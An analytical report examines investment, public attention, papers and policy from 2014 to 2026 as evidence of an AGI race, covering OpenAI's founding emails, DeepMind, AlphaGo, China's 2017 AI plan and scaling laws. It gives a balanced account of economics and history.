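# Investment, Public Attention and International Collaboration in AGI Research, 2014 to 2026, as Evidence of a Race

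## What would count as a race, and what the indicators measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Most AI systems in use before the 2020s did one kind of task, such as playing chess, recognising faces or filtering spam. A general system could do the work of an accountant, a chemist or a programmer without anyone rebuilding it for each job. In 2014 only a few small groups named AGI as their goal. By 2026 some of the world's largest companies were pursuing it, and the public and heads of state were arguing over it.

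People often call AGI research a race, which implies that each side goes faster because the others do. Growth alone does not establish that. When the price of oil rises, every oil company drills more, even if none of them is watching the others.

A race could also be between companies or between governments. A company race is a contest among AI developers, above all the frontier developers, which train the most capable models (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek and a few more). A state race is a contest between governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. Either could exist without the other. Two firms in San Francisco can race each other while the US and Chinese governments ignore them, and two governments can compete over chips while their companies mostly try to win customers. Evidence of a company race should appear in release dates, hiring and spending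 plans, and evidence of a state race in public budgets, in export controls (the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China) and in the reasons officials give for them.

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition usefully points to something measurable. In *Position*, written for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare nine definitions and identify gaps in this one. Some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear economic value. A system may also be able to do a job without creating economic value, because the law or public unease keeps it out of the workplace.

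Morris and colleagues proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and performance (how well it does them compared with people skilled at them). "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. They give a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills but not physical work. On this scale, the chess program Deep Blue was an Exceptional narrow system, and the chatbots of September 2023 were Emerging general systems.

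Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who co-wrote the scale, has since used two simpler terms, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg also proposes a test for AGI. The system must pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point.

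These thresholds are far apart. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at the Exceptional level and an earlier version of Legg's definition, which is close to minimal AGI, at the Competent level. Legg expects three to six years between minimal and full AGI. So one company could announce that it had won the race while a rival using another definition expected the race to continue for years.

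Something like this happened in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted test. Even on a single benchmark, the result can depend on the software used with the model. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, the model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Legg called it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI. The new DeepMind Institute, which he helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain,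 according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. This definition is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI.

Money has also depended on the definition of AGI. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse if OpenAI reached AGI. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the two companies had tied the term to returns of around $100 billion for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The AGI clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

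*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. It also distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. This matters for a race because a different company could come first at each stage.

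Nobody publishes a data series on "AGI investment", because there is so little agreement on what AGI means. Even with a shared definition, the spending would be hard to isolate. The same data centre may train a new model in March and run it for paying customers in June, and a developer has no obligation to tell outsiders how it divides the cost. Investment databases also sort by company and deal, not by research goal. The nearest category in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. This category received $143.2 billion of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI companies in 2025, or about 42%. Stanford HAI warns against reading the total as a precise measure of any one of its parts.

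This report therefore has to use figures for all of AI, including drug discovery, warehouse robots and marketing software, as a proxy for AGI figures. The proxy is least accurate in the early years, when AGI research was a very small part of the field and a boom in an area such as self-driving cars could raise the total without any change in AGI research. It becomes more accurate once much of the money goes to companies that train general-purpose models.

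### What makes a contest a race

In this report, a contest is a race if rivals respond to one another, most of the prize goes to whoever is first, and the contestants sacrifice something else for speed.

Response means that a company or government speeds up because of what a rival does or may do. The best evidence is a change of plan soon after a rival's move, and a record of why the people in charge changed the plan. Timing alone is weak evidence, since both rivals may be reacting to the same news.

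The size of the prize is harder to establish. Contestants have little reason to hurry if second place earns almost as much as first, as it does in many software markets. The usual argument that AGI is different is that an AI could automate most AI research, and its owner's lead would then grow by itself. The contestants' behaviour depends less on whether this is true than on whether they believe it.

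A contest counts as a race only if someone gives something up to go faster. A developer might cut short its safety tests, run at a loss or stop sharing its research, and a government might drop rules it would otherwise have kept. Without such sacrifices, the contest is ordinary competition, which most people would welcome.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The pledge directly addresses the response condition, although OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

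Scholars of international relations define a race mainly by how the competitors respond to each other. In an arms race, two or more states build up their forces against each other, each striving for superiority. The standard example is the naval race between Britain and Germany, in which the growth of the German navy after 1897 alarmed Britain and the two countries competed to build battleships until 1914. Such a race has no finish line, and false beliefs can drive it. During the Cold War, mistaken American fear of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour helped to increase American spending. Scholars disagree on whether arms races are associated with war. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many of them wasted resources and damaged relations, but that a state seeking only security may be right to race when attack is easier than defence, or when new technology makes its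 existing weapons obsolete.

In a patent race, as economists describe it, several firms spend money on research towards the same invention. The first to finish gets the patent, and the others get little for what they spent. Patent law defines what counts as winning and gives the winner a monopoly. Firms can spend more in total than the invention is worth to society, because each considers the whole prize and ignores how its entry affects the others' chances. A rival's lead can also lead a firm to spend less, since one that has fallen far behind may do best to give up.

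AGI fits neither model neatly. The first developer to reach it would not get exclusive rights to it, as the winner of a patent race does, and competitors may build something similar soon after. But those who think that a threshold exists, and that crossing it first would be decisive, see the contest as having an end, which a naval race does not.

### What the investment figures include

Most long-run figures on AI investment come from a single commercial database, run by the data company Quid, which Stanford HAI uses for the AI Index. Private investment, the narrower of its two totals, covers venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the data, describes the threshold as a minimum for each investment, not for each company. The difference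 could matter when comparing small start-ups across countries, but it hardly affects the global total because the largest deals dominate. Of 5,505 private funding events in 2025, 28 exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI's $40 billion round was equal to about 12% of the year's total.

Corporate investment is a broader total than private investment because it also includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings of shares. According to Our World in Data, it excludes companies' own research and development, their capital expenditure, public funding, and publicly traded companies. It therefore omits what Google or Microsoft spends on AI internally, which many readers assume "corporate" includes. The figure records only transactions in privately held AI companies. An acquisition pays a company's previous owners and may not finance any new research.

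Corporate investment in AI can swing for reasons that have little to do with AI. Our World in Data cites single large deals, interest rates and the mood of investors. Investment fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, even though ChatGPT was released during that period. If total investment measured rivalry, this fall would mean that rivalry nearly halved while it was becoming major news.

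Stanford HAI reports investment in current dollars. Our World in Data adjusts these figures for inflation, converting them to 2021 dollars with the US consumer price index because there is no price index for the things that AI money buys. The adjusted figures show what else people could have bought with the money, but not how much computing power they got for it, and the price of some of that technology has fallen fast.

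Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on its own long-lived assets. For the big technology companies, that now means mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Listed companies publish the figure in their accounts, so it is more reliable than an estimate based on news of deals. But it covers everything the company builds. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, and a Google data centre serves YouTube as well as AI research. Capex also excludes rented computing power, which is a running cost and so appears in no investment series. OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained most of their computing power from cloud providers. Stanford HAI tracks that spending separately, split into research, running models for users, and a remainder it cannot attribute to either.

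The deals that Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced in 2025 show how far the choice of series matters.

| Deal announced in 2025 | Private investment | Corporate investment | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a $600 million round for the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence, led by Alphabet's fund CapitalG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purchase of the energy and data centre developer Intersect for $4.75 billion plus debt | No | Yes, if Quid classes Intersect as an AI company | No |
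| Data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas, $40 billion through 2027 | No | No | Yes, as Google builds |
| $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf, whose key staff Google hired | No | No | Probably not |

CapitalG's money counts in two series because one total includes the other, while the Texas money counts in only one. The Windsurf fee probably counts in none, although it brought Google people and technology much as an acquisition would have. One might expect this sort of deal from a company trying to move quickly.

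The same dollar can also appear in more than one indicator. Quid records the money that investors put into OpenAI. OpenAI then pays a cloud provider, which uses the payment to build a data centre and reports the construction as capex. Adding private investment to capex to get "total AI spending" counts that dollar twice. OpenAI's contract with the cloud company Oracle, worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, would send a very large sum through the same steps. Like many headline figures, it is also a promise of future spending. The partners in Stargate, the American data centre venture announced in January 2025, planned to invest "between $100 billion and $500 billion" by 2029, a range too wide to include in any data series.

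Public money is the most important gap in the investment data for judging whether states are racing. The United States led China by 23 to 1 in private investment in 2025, but the Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which seek financial returns and serve policy goals, and the Quid figures leave them out. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, out of $912 billion across all industries. That sum covers more than two decades, so it cannot be added to a single year's private investment, but it is larger than the $132 billion of private investment that Quid records for China from 2013 to 2025. The figures also omit American public money, such as research grants and defence contracts. Even a ratio that included all public money would compare only the sizes of the two efforts and would not show whether either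 government was reacting to the other.

### Papers, searches and polls

Publication counts are the oldest measure of research effort. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) uses journal papers and patents as proxies for a country's capacity to innovate. A raw count gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough, and it depends on which papers the compiler classes as AI. A worse problem for AGI is that developers choose what to publish. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. A fall in a company's count may therefore reflect less research or more secrecy, and a race would make companies more secretive.

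Fattorini and colleagues rank 36 countries using 42 indicators, which range from papers and investment to laws and public opinion. The United States ranked first for 2023 by a wide margin, ahead of China and the United Kingdom. A panel of experts chose the weights, but users can change them and get a different order. A ranking like this doesn't by itself show that countries are racing, though newspapers often present it that way. The United Nations ranks countries by human development in much the same way, and that ranking isn't generally treated as proof of a race.

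Analysts usually measure international collaboration by counting papers whose authors work at institutions in two or more countries. Because the count goes by institution, it leaves out a paper that a Chinese scientist at Stanford writes with an American colleague. It may also count a paper by a single researcher with posts in both countries as a collaboration. It misses cooperation that produces no joint paper, such as sharing software or releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The number of joint papers can grow while their share of all papers shrinks, so a report that gives only one of these figures can mislead. A decline in either does not necessarily indicate rivalry, because visa rules, travel restrictions and shifts in research funding can also cause one.

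Web searches and Wikipedia page views are two measures of public attention. Google Trends, the most common source for searches, gives relative values instead of the number of searches. It scales each series so that the highest point in the chosen period equals 100, which means a new peak lowers all the earlier values. Wikipedia's page views are actual counts, but they cover only one site's readers and miss people who put the same question to a chatbot. In the United States, "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a line on the tax return, and few people know the AI meaning. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* puts the share who do at about 10% of the public and only 70% of those at the biggest AI conference. A search series for "AGI" follows a small and unusual group, while one for "artificial intelligence" includes searches about homework, share prices and films.

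Pollsters face the same problem, and mostly ask about AI in general. Their results show a trend only if they ask comparable samples the same question each time. Wording can greatly change even experts' answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but when the question was about the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Members of the public have thought about the matter less, so their answers are unlikely to be more consistent. A poll can show that people fear a race or want their country to win one, which may push a government to act, but it is not evidence that the government has acted.

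### Other reasons for investment to rise

Suppose the money series are accurate and all of them rise together. A race is one explanation among several.

Companies may be responding to the same technical opportunity. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are fairly regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a larger model will predictably be better, every company that can afford to build one has a reason to do so, whatever the others do. Sarma and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation when they describe capital investment as informed bets by people who stand to lose their own money.

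Customer demand is a simpler explanation. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, up from 78% a year earlier. A cloud provider whose customers are waiting for capacity will build more of it, just as an electricity company would.

AI investment may rise because capital is cheap. When interest rates are low and investors have money to place, they fund risky projects of every kind, including AI companies. If so, AI investment would rise and fall with financial conditions, as would investment in other young industries.

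The rise in investment may instead be a bubble, in which investors pay high prices because they expect to sell at higher ones. Spending in a bubble temporarily exceeds any plausible return. A bubble can look much like a race from the outside, since investors in a bubble and companies in a race both hurry to buy before others do.

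## 2014 to 2017: AGI gains laboratories, money and a public

At the start of 2014, AGI research had too little money for either a race or a bubble. Few people pursued AGI openly, and their annual conference had begun only in 2008. Many mainstream researchers thought the goal unscientific, or at least premature. The field had gone through two "AI winters", in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, when funders withdrew because researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. Scientists had a better chance of getting a grant or a university post if they worked on speech recognition or translation, where benchmarks could show progress every year.

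Opinion began to shift because of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained a neural network on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made to render video game graphics. Google, Facebook and other companies hurried to hire people who could build neural networks, mostly to improve products such as search and photo tagging.

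### Google buys DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of building general intelligence. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. They used the same program for every game and did not give it the rules, a small step towards generality.

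Google bought DeepMind, a firm with no product and fewer than a hundred employees, in January 2014. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to more than $500 million. Facebook had reportedly negotiated with DeepMind too.

DeepMind's sale to Google gave an AGI laboratory access to the company's money and computing power, and it made the goal harder for other researchers to dismiss. The sale is weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because Google and Facebook both wanted scarce specialists in neural networks and could have put them to work on products even if AGI was never built. In 2016 DeepMind reported that it had cut the energy Google used for cooling its data centres by up to 40%.

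### "Superintelligence" and the 2015 open letter

In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers had not intended, and that they might get no second chance to correct it. He also described how a race could make such a failure more likely. A project that feared losing would have a reason to skimp on safety if the first project to succeed could gain a decisive advantage over the rest. He recommended that developers collaborate.

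Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The wording was mild enough for people who disagreed about AGI to sign it. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking got most of the headlines, but DeepMind's founders and leading academics such as Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed.

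Days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. By July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. This was a lot for AI safety, which had hardly any funding before, but Musk's whole gift was at most a fortieth of what Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind.

Press coverage of AI was already growing before 2014. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017) analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009. The articles were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had recently become more common. The study covered only one American newspaper and looked at AI of every kind, not AGI in particular.

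### OpenAI as an answer to Google

The best evidence of a company race in this period is a set of emails among OpenAI's founders, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, and proposed starting with seven to ten people.

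Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December with $1 billion pledged. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, together about 14% of the pledge. OpenAI published these numbers while fighting Musk in court and had a motive to make his share look small, but Musk gave a similar sum in his own complaint. The pledge was therefore a poor measure of OpenAI's resources, but it is better evidence of rivalry, since Musk based the figure on competitors' spending.

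Besides donations, OpenAI had support from Microsoft. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if it helped promote Microsoft's cloud. Musk refused that condition, so Microsoft dropped it and offered a $50 million deal instead.

The founders also competed with DeepMind for staff. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked them all to promise to ignore other offers. In February 2016 Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits, one of whom was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares. Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

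These decisions meet the response condition for a race because OpenAI's leaders changed their plans in response to a rival and wrote down why. Musk also believed that there would be only one winner. He wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Brockman and his co-founder Sutskever later recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. When Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016, Musk answered that no single company or person should control AI, and that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI for that reason.

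There is less evidence that anyone had yet sacrificed much for speed. OpenAI paid more for researchers than it had planned, but it kept publishing its work. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment. In July 2017 he reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. Companies in an all-out race would be unlikely to help each other in this way.

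The emails also come only from OpenAI's side. Altman heard about the counteroffers second-hand, and DeepMind, which had Google's backing, had much less reason to worry about OpenAI than the reverse.

By mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders had a second reason, independent of rivals, to want more money. Sutskever explained that researchers could now use hundreds of GPUs for a single experiment, whereas large clusters had previously been useful mainly for running many small experiments. As a result, the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and 55 staff. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He thought the hardware for AGI might ultimately cost less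 than $10 billion.

In the same email he called for OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". So both technical opportunity and rivalry appear as motives in the request for funds, and the amount requested does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI says its leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a non-profit could raise. This led to its later change of structure.

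### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to win by checking every line of play, and many experts expected people to stay ahead of computers for another decade. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with two kinds of neural network, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself.

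AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, though DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. That October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

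None of these programs had general intelligence, since they could only play Go. But a laboratory that aimed at AGI had beaten the experts' forecasts in front of a huge audience. Musk sent his message about being whipped by DeepMind a few weeks after the news of the Fan Hui match. In it he mentioned DeepMind's "major progress" and said the company was causing him "extreme mental stress".

The audience was largest in East Asia, where Go has the most players. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched the Lee Sedol match. He called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a space programme. Before Ke Jie's match, the Chinese authorities reportedly told the country's media not to show it live.

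### China's 2017 plan

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, eight weeks after AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie. The match is very unlikely to have prompted the plan, although the timing has led people to treat the plan as a response to AlphaGo. The State Council had finished the document on 8 July, six weeks after the match, and ministries seldom agree on a long national plan that quickly.

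The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate. Two months later, in May 2016, the government issued an earlier AI plan, translated in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Its goal was already for Chinese AI to catch up with the rest of the world by 2018. However, officials presented the plan as a way to carry out a 2015 State Council policy on spreading the internet through the economy, which was issued before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo's first victory.

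Analysts who translated the 2017 plan also found domestic causes. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) describe the plan as a product of central planning and "not a moonshot". They believe the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been losing influence, drove the plan partly to stay relevant. They do not mention AlphaGo. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

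AlphaGo probably made senior Chinese officials pay more attention to AI, and may have helped to turn an industrial programme into a national strategy, but there is little direct evidence for this. The State Council does not mention AlphaGo or DeepMind in the plan. One reason it gives is that the main developed countries were adopting their own AI strategies, as the United States had done in October 2016.

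DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out targets for three dates.

| Year | Position of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

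The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the time, according to CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). The targets are for the size of the industry, and the State Council gave no total for government spending, so the plan does not supply the missing data on public money.

The State Council's plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), uses the usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, only once, in a list of topics for basic research. The item concerns mathematical models and theories, and DigiChina translates the term as "common AI". Whether the term refers to AGI here is disputed. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats the item as the point at which general intelligence became a long-term research goal, but acknowledges that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not mention AGI by name. A commenter on the forum post *China declares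 AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which does not imply human-level ability.

The State Council comes closer to AGI in another passage, where it asks researchers to develop systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But these systems are hybrids of people and machines, and none of the targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030 depends on building one. The narrower translation fits the document better because almost all of it concerns applications in areas such as factories, hospitals, courts, traffic and defence.

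The plan is mixed evidence of a state race. The State Council uses the language of a race when it calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says it wants a first-mover advantage. But it also encourages Chinese companies to work with leading foreign institutes and invites foreign companies to open research centres in China. The plan's translators differed in emphasis in their parts of the same analysis. Rogier Creemers thought that Chinese leaders were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. Elsa Kania thought that Chinese leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition and that China might overtake the United States.

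Musk reacted immediately to the Chinese plan, sending Brockman and Sutskever a news report about it on 21 July with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He added that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually to a "government project". The plan reinforced a decision already under way, since the founders had been discussing a for-profit structure because of the cost of computing. Even so, some of the people building AGI were treating a state as a rival when no state had yet made AGI a goal.

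### How little of the investment went to AGI

Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $14.6 billion in 2013, $19.0 billion in 2014, $25.4 billion in 2015, $33.8 billion in 2016 and $53.7 billion in 2017. Annual investment nearly tripled between 2014 and 2017, and it grew fastest in 2017, when it rose 59%.

Very little of this money went to laboratories that aimed at AGI. The reported price Google paid for DeepMind equalled 2–3% of the 2014 total, and that money went to DeepMind's shareholders. Vicarious, a Californian start-up that hoped to build human-level AI, raised $40 million the same year. Gifts to OpenAI and Google's later spending on DeepMind do not count as investment.

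In 2016, DeepMind spent about $138 million on staff costs for some 400 people, according to its accounts, and OpenAI spent about $11 million, according to its tax filing. Together that is equal to 0.4% of the year's corporate investment. A full count would also include DeepMind's computing, the smaller groups among the 45 AGI projects that the researcher Seth Baum identified in 2017, and perhaps part of Google Brain and of Facebook's laboratory, which did similar research without making AGI their stated purpose. Even if the total were several times larger, AGI's share would be very small.

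The growth came from elsewhere. In 2017 the chipmaker Intel bought Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, for $15.3 billion. If Quid, the source of the figures, classes Mobileye as an AI company, the deal accounts for about three-quarters of the increase over 2016.

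## 2018 to October 2022: larger models make AGI research expensive

OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, mainly for computing power. This was partly a hunch, because nobody had established how much a given amount of extra computing power would improve an AI system. By the middle of 2020, researchers had measured this for language models, and the results gave anyone who wanted to build AGI a reason to spend as much as they could raise.

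### The case for larger models

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Their estimate did not measure what developers gained from the increase.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much language models improve with more parameters and more training text. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text, and parameters are the numerical settings that a network adjusts as it learns. The researchers trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, varied the amount of text a thousandfold, and recorded each model's loss, a score that falls as its predictions improve.

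The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying a resource by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For the number of parameters, N, the relationship was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. For computing power the exponent was about 0.05, provided that the developer divided it well between a larger model and more training. Ten times as much computing power then cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

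Progress was therefore dependable but very expensive. The arrangement of the network, such as its number of layers, made little difference, so a small laboratory couldn't expect to catch up by arranging the same number of parameters more cleverly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. Their results also left open how much more a larger model would be able to do, because a lower loss is not the same as greater intelligence.

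OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, gave a partial answer. The largest language models had already grown from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft each holding the record for a time. GPT-3 had 175 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of tasks without retraining it for any. They gave it an instruction, sometimes with worked examples, and let it continue the text. On a set of trivia questions it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of models that were trained specially for such questions and also had to answer from memory.

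Earlier systems usually needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-2, which was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, mostly could not learn a task from a few examples, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But it was more general than earlier systems, mostly because OpenAI had made it larger.

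In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), one participant compared the steady gains from increasing model size to "a law of physics or thermodynamics". Another called GPT-3 the first system for which "it's not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI". Participants also suggested that OpenAI might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results.

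That forecast was about right, at least for model size. The Chinese company Huawei announced a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a slightly larger one in May. By April 2022 DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft working with Nvidia had all built models larger than GPT-3. Rivalry would explain this, but so would the scaling results, which OpenAI had published.

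In March 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about four times as much text, outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion. Developers could now train a better model on the same budget, but they could still improve their models further by spending more.

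Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated what this growth cost. They looked at 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computing power when it came out. For each model, they added the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the final training run. This cost per model grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, which implies a 33-fold rise between 2018 and 2022.

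By this method, the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, was about $4 million. For GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in March 2023, it was $90 million. These figures include only part of the chips' purchase price, because the chips remain useful afterwards. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. A company that wanted to compete had to spend that much itself or find a cloud provider willing to do so.

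### OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI began seeking that kind of money before the scaling results were published. Musk, its largest early donor, left the board in February 2018 and reduced his commitment. That December he wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in resources. He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed billions a year immediately.

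In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the original non-profit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers.

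OpenAI had to pay market rates for computing, while its main rivals, Google and other companies with cloud businesses, did not (Fortune, 2019). That October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019).

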